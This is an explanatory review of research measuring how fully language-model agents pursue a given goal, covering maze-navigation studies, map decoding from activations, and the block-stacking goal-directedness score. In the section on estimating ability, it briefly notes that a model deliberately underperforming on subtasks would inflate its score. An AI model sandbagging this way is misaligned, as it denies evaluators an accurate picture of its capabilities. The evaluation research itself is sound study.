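The children also had much finer control than the models. They could act at every time step, while a model wrote a short script, such as "turn 90 degrees, go 10 units", and got one new picture after the script had run. A model that turned all the way around could therefore miss food that was in view only during the turn. Models could use no more than 30 scripts per task. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, overshot it and had to come back, so they were evidently trying to reach it. These models are more than two years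 old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### How much the controls matter

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine laboratory tests for rodents, including several mazes, into grids of text. AI models got no description of the task and had to discover the goal from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7% across the tests, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. The comparison with rodents is loose because Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves and took each model's best result from three ways of drawing each test.

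Bugaud also varied the controls for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It succeeded in 20% of trials when it could choose up to sixteen moves at a time, and in 57% when Bugaud cut its record of past observations to the most recent one. These figures are rough, with only 15 trials per test, but the rewards were the same throughout, so a difference in the goal can't explain the gap. Anthropic, which makes Claude, dealt with a similar problem by pausing a simulator between a model's decisions. Without the pauses, the models would have failed many tests just because they reacted too slowly.

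### A language model in a fully visible grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further by examining a model's internal workings to find the cause of its wrong turns. They presented *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. It received each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. The researchers told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. Because it could see the whole grid, it did not need to explore or remember hidden areas.

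Each grid had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and one of six wall densities, from 0 (no internal walls) to 1 (a maze with no loops). For each combination of size and density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. A run ended once the model had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path required. If the shortest path took 20 steps, the model had 30, enough to take five steps the wrong way and retrace them.

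The main measure was the share of the model's moves that were the best available from its current square. This fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without internal walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The instruction was the same throughout, and the model reached the goal without error when nothing was in the way, so its mistakes in the mazes look much more like limited ability than a missing goal. The model ran at "low" reasoning effort because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning on large or dense grids, so some of the mistakes may reflect too little computation.

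Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them (swapped rows and columns) or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy or success across 300 pairs of grids. They took this as a sign that the model responds to the structure of the task and not to incidental features of a grid. But the test could easily miss a bias. Suppose a model does better when the goal is above it. If the original grids had goals in every direction, rotating them all would help on some and hurt on others, and the average would barely change.

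### Keys and doors

In another variant, a locked door blocked the path, and the model had to fetch a key to get through. This is close to a real detour, since the model may have to move away from the goal first. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a third variant, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

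Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions' long explanation of how keys and doors work may also have contributed. In the second variant, the model nearly always reached the goal anyway, so the key distracted it but did not replace the goal.

### Reading a map from the model's activations

A model can choose a bad move because it has misread the grid. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the model's own picture of the grid and judged its moves against that:

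1. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded them at a middle layer of the model, after it had read the grid and before it began to reason.
2. They trained a classifier, here a small neural network, on these activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, it predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.
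3. They ran the classifier on every square of a grid and assembled the predictions into a map. The squares with the highest probability of being the agent and the goal became their positions on the map.
4. They worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the moves the model had made.

Suppose the goal is two squares up and one to the left, but the decoded map puts it two up and one to the right. If the model moves right, the move is wrong on the true grid but correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of wrong moves that are correct on the decoded map.

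| Grids | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
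| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The recovery rate averaged 57.9% across the five grid sizes. A model heading for the goal with a faulty map would make wrong moves that fit the decoded map. A model without the goal would have no particular reason to move towards the goal's location on that map. By Bayes' rule, a wrong move that fits the decoded map should therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks the goal than one that fits neither the decoded map nor the real grid.

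### Why the decoded map doesn't settle the question

The classifier labelled only about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal fairly well, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A decoded map can therefore be wrong where the model's internal representation is right, and a careless move could match that incorrect map by chance. To measure how often this happens, researchers could pick wrong moves at random and count how many fit the decoded map.

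The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5% on average). If the decoded map accurately copied what the model acts on, it should have predicted the moves at least as well. Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse of the recovery rate, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. Combining the two rates shows that, on 15 × 15 grids, about 13% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and about 13% were right only on the true grid. On 7 × 7 grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%, respectively.

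The researchers think part of the problem is that they reduced a blurry decoded map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates makes more moves count as right, however the model chooses them.

The researchers decoded the map before the model started to reason. The model could still read the text of the grid while it reasoned, and it could have corrected an early misreading or introduced a new mistake. Maps decoded after reasoning were less accurate, at about 60% compared with 75% before. The researchers suggest that by then the activations hold less information about the layout and more about the next move. In support of this, a separate decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after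 reasoning, compared with 42% from those before.

To find out whether a decoded map guides behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's move changes. Arghal and colleagues did this by activation patching, using only 7 × 7 grids. They ran the model on a second grid, in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere, and copied activations from that run into a run on the original grid. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did, but that is close to showing the model the second grid or giving it the second answer. The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers, but nobody has yet shown that the model acts on the map the classifier reads.

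### Giving a model the correct map

It's easier to give a model a correct map of the maze. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, showed models pictures of 100 mazes and asked for the exact shortest path, or a statement that no path existed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from the pictures and 90 when given the same mazes as correct text grids, with the same reasoning effort. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2 to 80. In one maze, an earlier Opus model misread an 8 × 8 grid as 10 × 10 and then searched carefully for a path through the wrong grid.

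The request was the same in both versions, so a missing goal can't explain why the models failed on so many of the pictures. This is stronger evidence than the recovery rate, because the failures mostly disappeared when Rodríguez Salgado replaced the faulty map. The task is less like a detour, though, since the model writes out a whole route without running into obstacles along the way. The text may also have helped because the models handle that format more easily, not only because it was correct. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Das and Dube (2026) found that four other models' success at mazes depended on how the researchers represented the maze and worded the prompt.

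Performance also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, solved 96 of the pictured mazes with a medium reasoning budget and 15 with none. On ten harder 20-by-20 mazes, it got four right, three of which had no path. On two of the other six, it reached its output limit before completing an answer.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) tests a model's component skills separately on mazes from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30, to distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but doesn't use it while navigating. It also includes non-spatial questions about the same maze text, to check whether the model simply has trouble with long passages. These questions serve as a control, similar to the opaque barrier in an animal experiment.

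### Finding a way through partly hidden grids

Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which the model could see only squares up to three away and kept a record of what it had uncovered. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. More reasoning effort didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models tended to reason about the next step from their current square and seldom about where they had been. The researchers gave no success rates for these trials and left partly hidden grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether failures there came from poor ability or a weak goal.

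Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte reported better results in April 2026, in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*. They used 19-by-21 grids in which each move revealed a small window around the agent. Their easiest layout is a barrier task, in which a single wall stands between the agent and the goal, and the agent has to give up its first heading and go around. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both succeeded every time, GPT-5 in the minimum of 26 steps and GPT-OSS-120B in 28 or 29. Random moves reached the goal in 8% of attempts.

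Both models also succeeded every time in two more complicated layouts, but took longer routes. In one, GPT-5 took 44 to 48 steps where 25 would have been enough. Some of the extra steps were not mistakes, since nobody can know the shortest path through a grid before seeing it. These results may look better than those of Arghal and colleagues because the models received different information. Sandfuchs and colleagues always showed the goal's position and gave the model only the current and previous maps, because models had looped in their trials when given longer histories. Arghal and colleagues supplied the full history, and the goal could be out of sight.

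Several weaker models never got around the single wall with the basic instructions. Many of them tended to move up or right, and in a corner with walls on those two sides they could get caught in a loop for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred, especially when they had to explore without a target. A model that appears to have no goal can be failing because it has trouble choosing moves. Llama 3.3 70B got around the single wall every time with the basic instructions, but only 38% of the time after the researchers added five worked examples of moves. The examples didn't change the goal, so they must have interfered with how the model chose its moves.

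In July 2026, strong models still failed most runs in harder hidden mazes. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested agents that saw no map and learned only the result of each move, such as being blocked by a wall. The hardest mazes he tried with strong models had 20 squares, with rivers that swept the agent along and pits that moved it elsewhere. The agent had to find a key, open a chest and leave by the exit within 200 steps. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 40%, compared with 3% for random moves.

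When Potapov had the models write notes to themselves before each move, their success rose to 60% and 70%. He ran only a few trials, so luck may explain some of the gain, and writing notes also gave the models more computation per move. Since the goal and the mazes stayed the same, many of the earlier failures probably came from losing track of the maze, which is a limit on ability.

These results may already understate what the best agents can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4 of the 100 pictured mazes, and its successor solved 31. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (July 2026) found that general-purpose agents with very simple controls could rival systems trained specifically for navigation in simulated buildings.

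## Measuring an AI agent's pursuit of a goal against its own ability

An agent's success rate depends on both its ability and how fully it uses that ability. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking inside a model. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them from behaviour alone, by estimating what a model can do and scoring how much of that ability it uses. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

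### The score

An agent's return is the total reward it earns on a task. Everitt and colleagues' score is

GD = [R(agent) − R(random)] / [R(full use) − R(random)]

R(agent) is the agent's average return, and R(random) is the average return from choosing actions at random. R(full use) is the average return the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities.

Suppose random play earns 10 points, the agent earns 16, full use of its ability would earn 18 and perfect play would earn 30. On a scale from random play to full use of its ability, the agent scores (16 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.75. On a scale from random to perfect play, it scores only (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.30. The agent is using most of its ability, but the 0.30 alone could suggest that it was hardly trying.

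Suppose a more able agent earns 24 points, when full use of its ability would earn 30. It scores 0.70 on both measures, so it does much better at the task but uses slightly less of its ability.

A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its ability, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random play. A score above 1 is a sign that the researchers have underestimated the agent's ability.

### Blocks of uncertain height

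Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. The models could reason in writing before each action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that measurements might be noisy, that repeating them would help and that they could take as many as they needed.

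| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two highest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
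| Combined | Plan and build in the same way, but starting with unknown heights | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the one the model chose, and the next message had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

Repeated measurement greatly reduces ranking errors in this world. If two blocks have true heights of 9 and 10 centimetres, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about 23% of the time, but one that averages five measurements of each will do so only about 5% of the time.

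### Estimating full use of ability

Nobody can directly observe what a model would achieve by using its abilities fully, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from the subtasks. For the information-gathering task, they asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded the errors in its answers. They then repeated this simulation 10,000 times:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the full task.
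2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's errors on the height subtask.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem highest and record the tower's true height.
4. Stack two blocks at random and record that height as the baseline.

Suppose three blocks have true heights of 9.5, 8.0 and 7.6 centimetres, and the simulation draws measurement errors of +0.1, −0.3 and +0.4. The measured heights are then 9.6, 7.7 and 8.0 centimetres, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 17.1 centimetres high, while the best possible tower is 17.5. R(full use) is the average height of all these simulated towers, so a model that measures less accurately is held to a lower standard.

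The other tasks use longer versions of the same method. For example, the simulated agent considers only as many arrangements as the model managed to list when listing them was its only task.

Small differences in height can change the score considerably. With three blocks of random height, the combined height of two chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, while that of the tallest two averages 16.25. A model that could measure perfectly would therefore score 0.2 lower if it lost a quarter of a centimetre on average.

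### Models that measured too little

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with each number of blocks. The researchers excluded runs, mostly by smaller models, that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100.

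Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Several models fully used their abilities on the cognitive-effort task, in which they already had the heights.

The models often did badly because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when its whole task was to find a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and it built suboptimal towers.

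Lack of ability does not explain this failure well. The model had the same measuring tool in both tasks, used it more carefully in the smaller one, and wrote that more readings would help. Its behaviour resembles that of a dog that goes around a panel for sausage but not for kibble, although here the size of the task changed rather than the reward.

A model can take few measurements without being careless. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. A model that measures blocks to compare their heights can reasonably stop measuring the ones that are clearly too short. The lower towers are therefore better evidence of unused ability than the number of readings.

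The plan-and-execute task shows how the score differs from success. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but scored very high, because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. The two GPT-4 models built almost perfectly when they only had to build, but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower.

### Starting again after a fall

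Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by asking models to stack fifteen blocks in one tower. When the tower reached a certain height, a simulated wind blew it down, and the model could stop or start again. One GPT-4 model stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at eleven blocks, but the model wrote that it was "determined to complete this task" and then stacked all fifteen.

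A model may stop because it expects to fail again, even if it is still pursuing the goal. The message after the fall described strong winds that made building very difficult, and the GPT-4 model gave the wind as its reason. The models that rebuilt more tended to have higher goal-directedness scores, but the three Gemini models, out of eight models in total, didn't fit this pattern. The falling-tower results therefore give only modest support to the main score.

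### Prompts meant to change effort

Encouragement shouldn't help a model that is already using its full ability. When Everitt and colleagues added "Really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the information-gathering task, its performance improved. Performance got worse when they told the model that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were clearest with five blocks. This is good evidence that the model had unused ability, but even with encouragement it performed far below the level estimated for full use of that ability.

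*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar prompts on five models with a wider range of tasks, including programming and creative writing. Another language model rated the answers for effort and quality. Prompts that called the task futile or meaningless reduced effort and performance in all five models, while encouraging prompts had mixed effects.

One of the discouraging prompts told the model that there was no point in trying hard, so a model that wrote a shorter answer might have been following instructions. The prompt could have changed what the model took its goal to be, as well as how fully it pursued that goal.

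Models' ratings of their own motivation don't solve the problem either. Nahum and colleagues found that these ratings correlated at 0.90 with a factor that combined interest, challenge and value, but also at 0.80 with a factor that combined mastery and lack of fear. A low rating could therefore reflect low expected performance.

### Whether combining subtasks is an ability

Everitt and colleagues assume in their simulation that a model that can do each subtask can also combine them. If it can't, a missing ability will show up in the score as weak pursuit of the goal. Suppose the agent in the first example could earn 18 points only if someone else organised the work, and could earn at most 16 by itself. Its score should then be 1, not 0.75.

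The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it nearly always included the right plan, such as measuring the blocks before deciding how to stack them. In the three tasks with two towers, however, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

Other experiments show that combining skills can be hard in itself. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), language models had to combine separately learned skills, such as operations on digits. Average accuracy was 0.9% to 7.6% when a model had to use two skills in a single call, but 88% to 100% when it could use them in two calls. The digit skills usually combined well with operations that had appeared in the models' training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that giving models examples of simple tasks could make them worse at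 tasks that combined the simple ones.

The block tasks are less demanding in this respect because a model takes one action at a time and can finish measuring before it plans. They are closer to the two-call condition, in which the models did well. Difficulty in combining skills may still explain part of the shortfall, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model would stop measuring after noting that it needed more readings.

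A longer conversation could also make a model less accurate. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks in one conversation, asking for each block's height and then for the towers. The models generally did better than on the ordinary full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some settings. Length alone therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But because they told the models what to do next, this test can't distinguish weak pursuit of the goal from poor planning.

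The subtasks may also affect one another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models make more mistakes when the conversation contains their earlier mistakes. The simulation misses this effect because it draws the errors for each subtask separately. In the plan-and-execute task, a few early errors could lead to more, and the model would seem to be using less of its ability. This effect is less likely to explain why a model takes too few measurements, since measuring comes at the start.

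### When the estimate of ability is too low

The subtasks show what a model does when given only a small job, which may be less than it can do. In the published transcripts of the height subtask, models took three to five readings, although they could have taken a hundred. Averaging five readings leaves a typical error of about 4.5% of the block's height, while averaging a hundred would leave 1%. A score of 1 therefore means that a model was as careful in the full task as in the subtasks, but it might have been able to do better.

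Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on small tasks needing less motivation than large ones. A model that puts little effort into both can still get a high score. In the first example, if the estimate of the agent's full-use return from the subtasks were 16 instead of 18, its score would rise from 0.75 to 1. A model that deliberately underperforms on the subtasks would raise its score in the same way.

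Researchers also have to decide whether ability means a model's average performance or its best. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), AI agents had three attempts at reproducing results from each of a set of astrophysics papers. Their best attempts were much better than their average ones, so using the average to estimate ability would understate what the agents could sometimes do.

A model's other goals can also lower its score. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. Everitt and colleagues compare this conflict with an animal's trade-off between getting food and saving energy. A low score shows that a model didn't pursue the stated goal as fully as it could have, but the model may have been pursuing another goal at the same time.

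More effort isn't always better, since a model that keeps measuring indefinitely won't build a tower. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring a model's tendencies separately from its abilities, with an ideal range for each task, so that a model can fail by having too much or too little of a tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) turns this into a set of tests in which system prompts push a model up or down a scale from −3 to +3. One of the tendencies is answering questions beyond one's knowledge, which matters in tests where half the questions have no answer in the text.

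### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) assess how well they can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a goal, compared with assuming that it acts at random. Their method doesn't estimate the agent's ability. Tom Everitt co-wrote both this paper and the block-building study.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes the right way with probability p, the best prediction under the cheese hypothesis also gives that direction a probability of p. The score is

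MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − ln ½

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The method doesn't assume that only a perfect agent has the goal, since it compares the mouse with cheese-seekers at every level of competence and uses the one that predicts its behaviour best.

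But a mouse could miss the cheese 20% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell or because it sometimes doesn't bother. Giving one point for cheese and none otherwise, so that random choice earns 0.5, the two methods compare like this:

| Mouse | Finds the cheese | Prediction score | Share of ability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of smell, always follows it | 80% | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Perfect sense of smell, sometimes ignores it | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
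| Perfect sense of smell, always follows it | 100% | 0.69 | 1.0 |

The prediction score doesn't distinguish between the two mice that succeed 80% of the time. It would if the researchers knew what each mouse smells and predicted its movement from that instead of from the cheese's real position. The mouse that always follows its poor sense of smell would then score 0.69. The researchers would therefore still need a separate test of ability, in this case of each mouse's sense of smell.

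A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a prediction score of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that an agent that acted perfectly scored lower as they made the target area larger, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

Researchers can use this method to search for a goal nobody has specified, whereas Everitt and colleagues' score only measures pursuit of a goal the researchers have chosen. But they still have to pick which outcomes to examine, and they can miss what the agent is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score doesn't prove an agent lacks a goal. The calculations may also become impractical in large environments.

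### What behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, since all three goals can lead to the same movements. The block tasks have a similar problem. A model that measures each block once does badly if its goal is the highest possible tower, but could do very well if its goal is a fairly high tower in few steps.

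The score is still useful despite this objection, but its meaning is more limited. Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt, so they can reasonably ask how fully a model pursues it, though a low score doesn't show that the model pursues goals weakly in general.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it does as well as an optimal stone would. They acknowledge that controlling for ability could in theory deal with such cases. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the stone no score, because a stone using its full ability would do no better than one acting at random, and the formula then divides 0 by 0. That is the right result, because a stone's failure to reach cheese doesn't show whether it wants cheese.

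Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine whether past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new situation. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done so far:

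| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI has the same goal throughout and gives current patients treatment B in either case, but someone who has only watched it can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. Observing it in more environments can narrow the possibilities.

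These are worst-case results because they allow every set of beliefs that fits the data, however unlikely, but they still show why a high score in the block world doesn't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order across their four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, but all four tasks were set in the same small world.

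### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the block-building experiment with models released in 2026. Everitt and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The 2025 scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents.

More recent studies have found similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose one of two other agents to do a job in each of 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they kept choosing the worse one. This resembles measuring too little, but we can't tell how much of their ability they used without a separate test of whether they could compare the two accurately.

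*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives more reason to suspect limited ability. Reasoning models expressed an intention to explore in 92% of their reasoning traces, but stronger intentions didn't go with more novel or rarer choices. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, stronger intentions did go with such choices. The models may therefore have explored poorly partly because they couldn't tell where they were most uncertain.

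Researchers could apply the same test to the block experiment by showing a model how likely its current measurements are to put the blocks in the wrong order. If it then took more measurements and built better towers, part of the earlier shortfall probably came from misjudging its own uncertainty. If it still stopped after measuring each block once, weak pursuit of the stated goal would be a better explanation.
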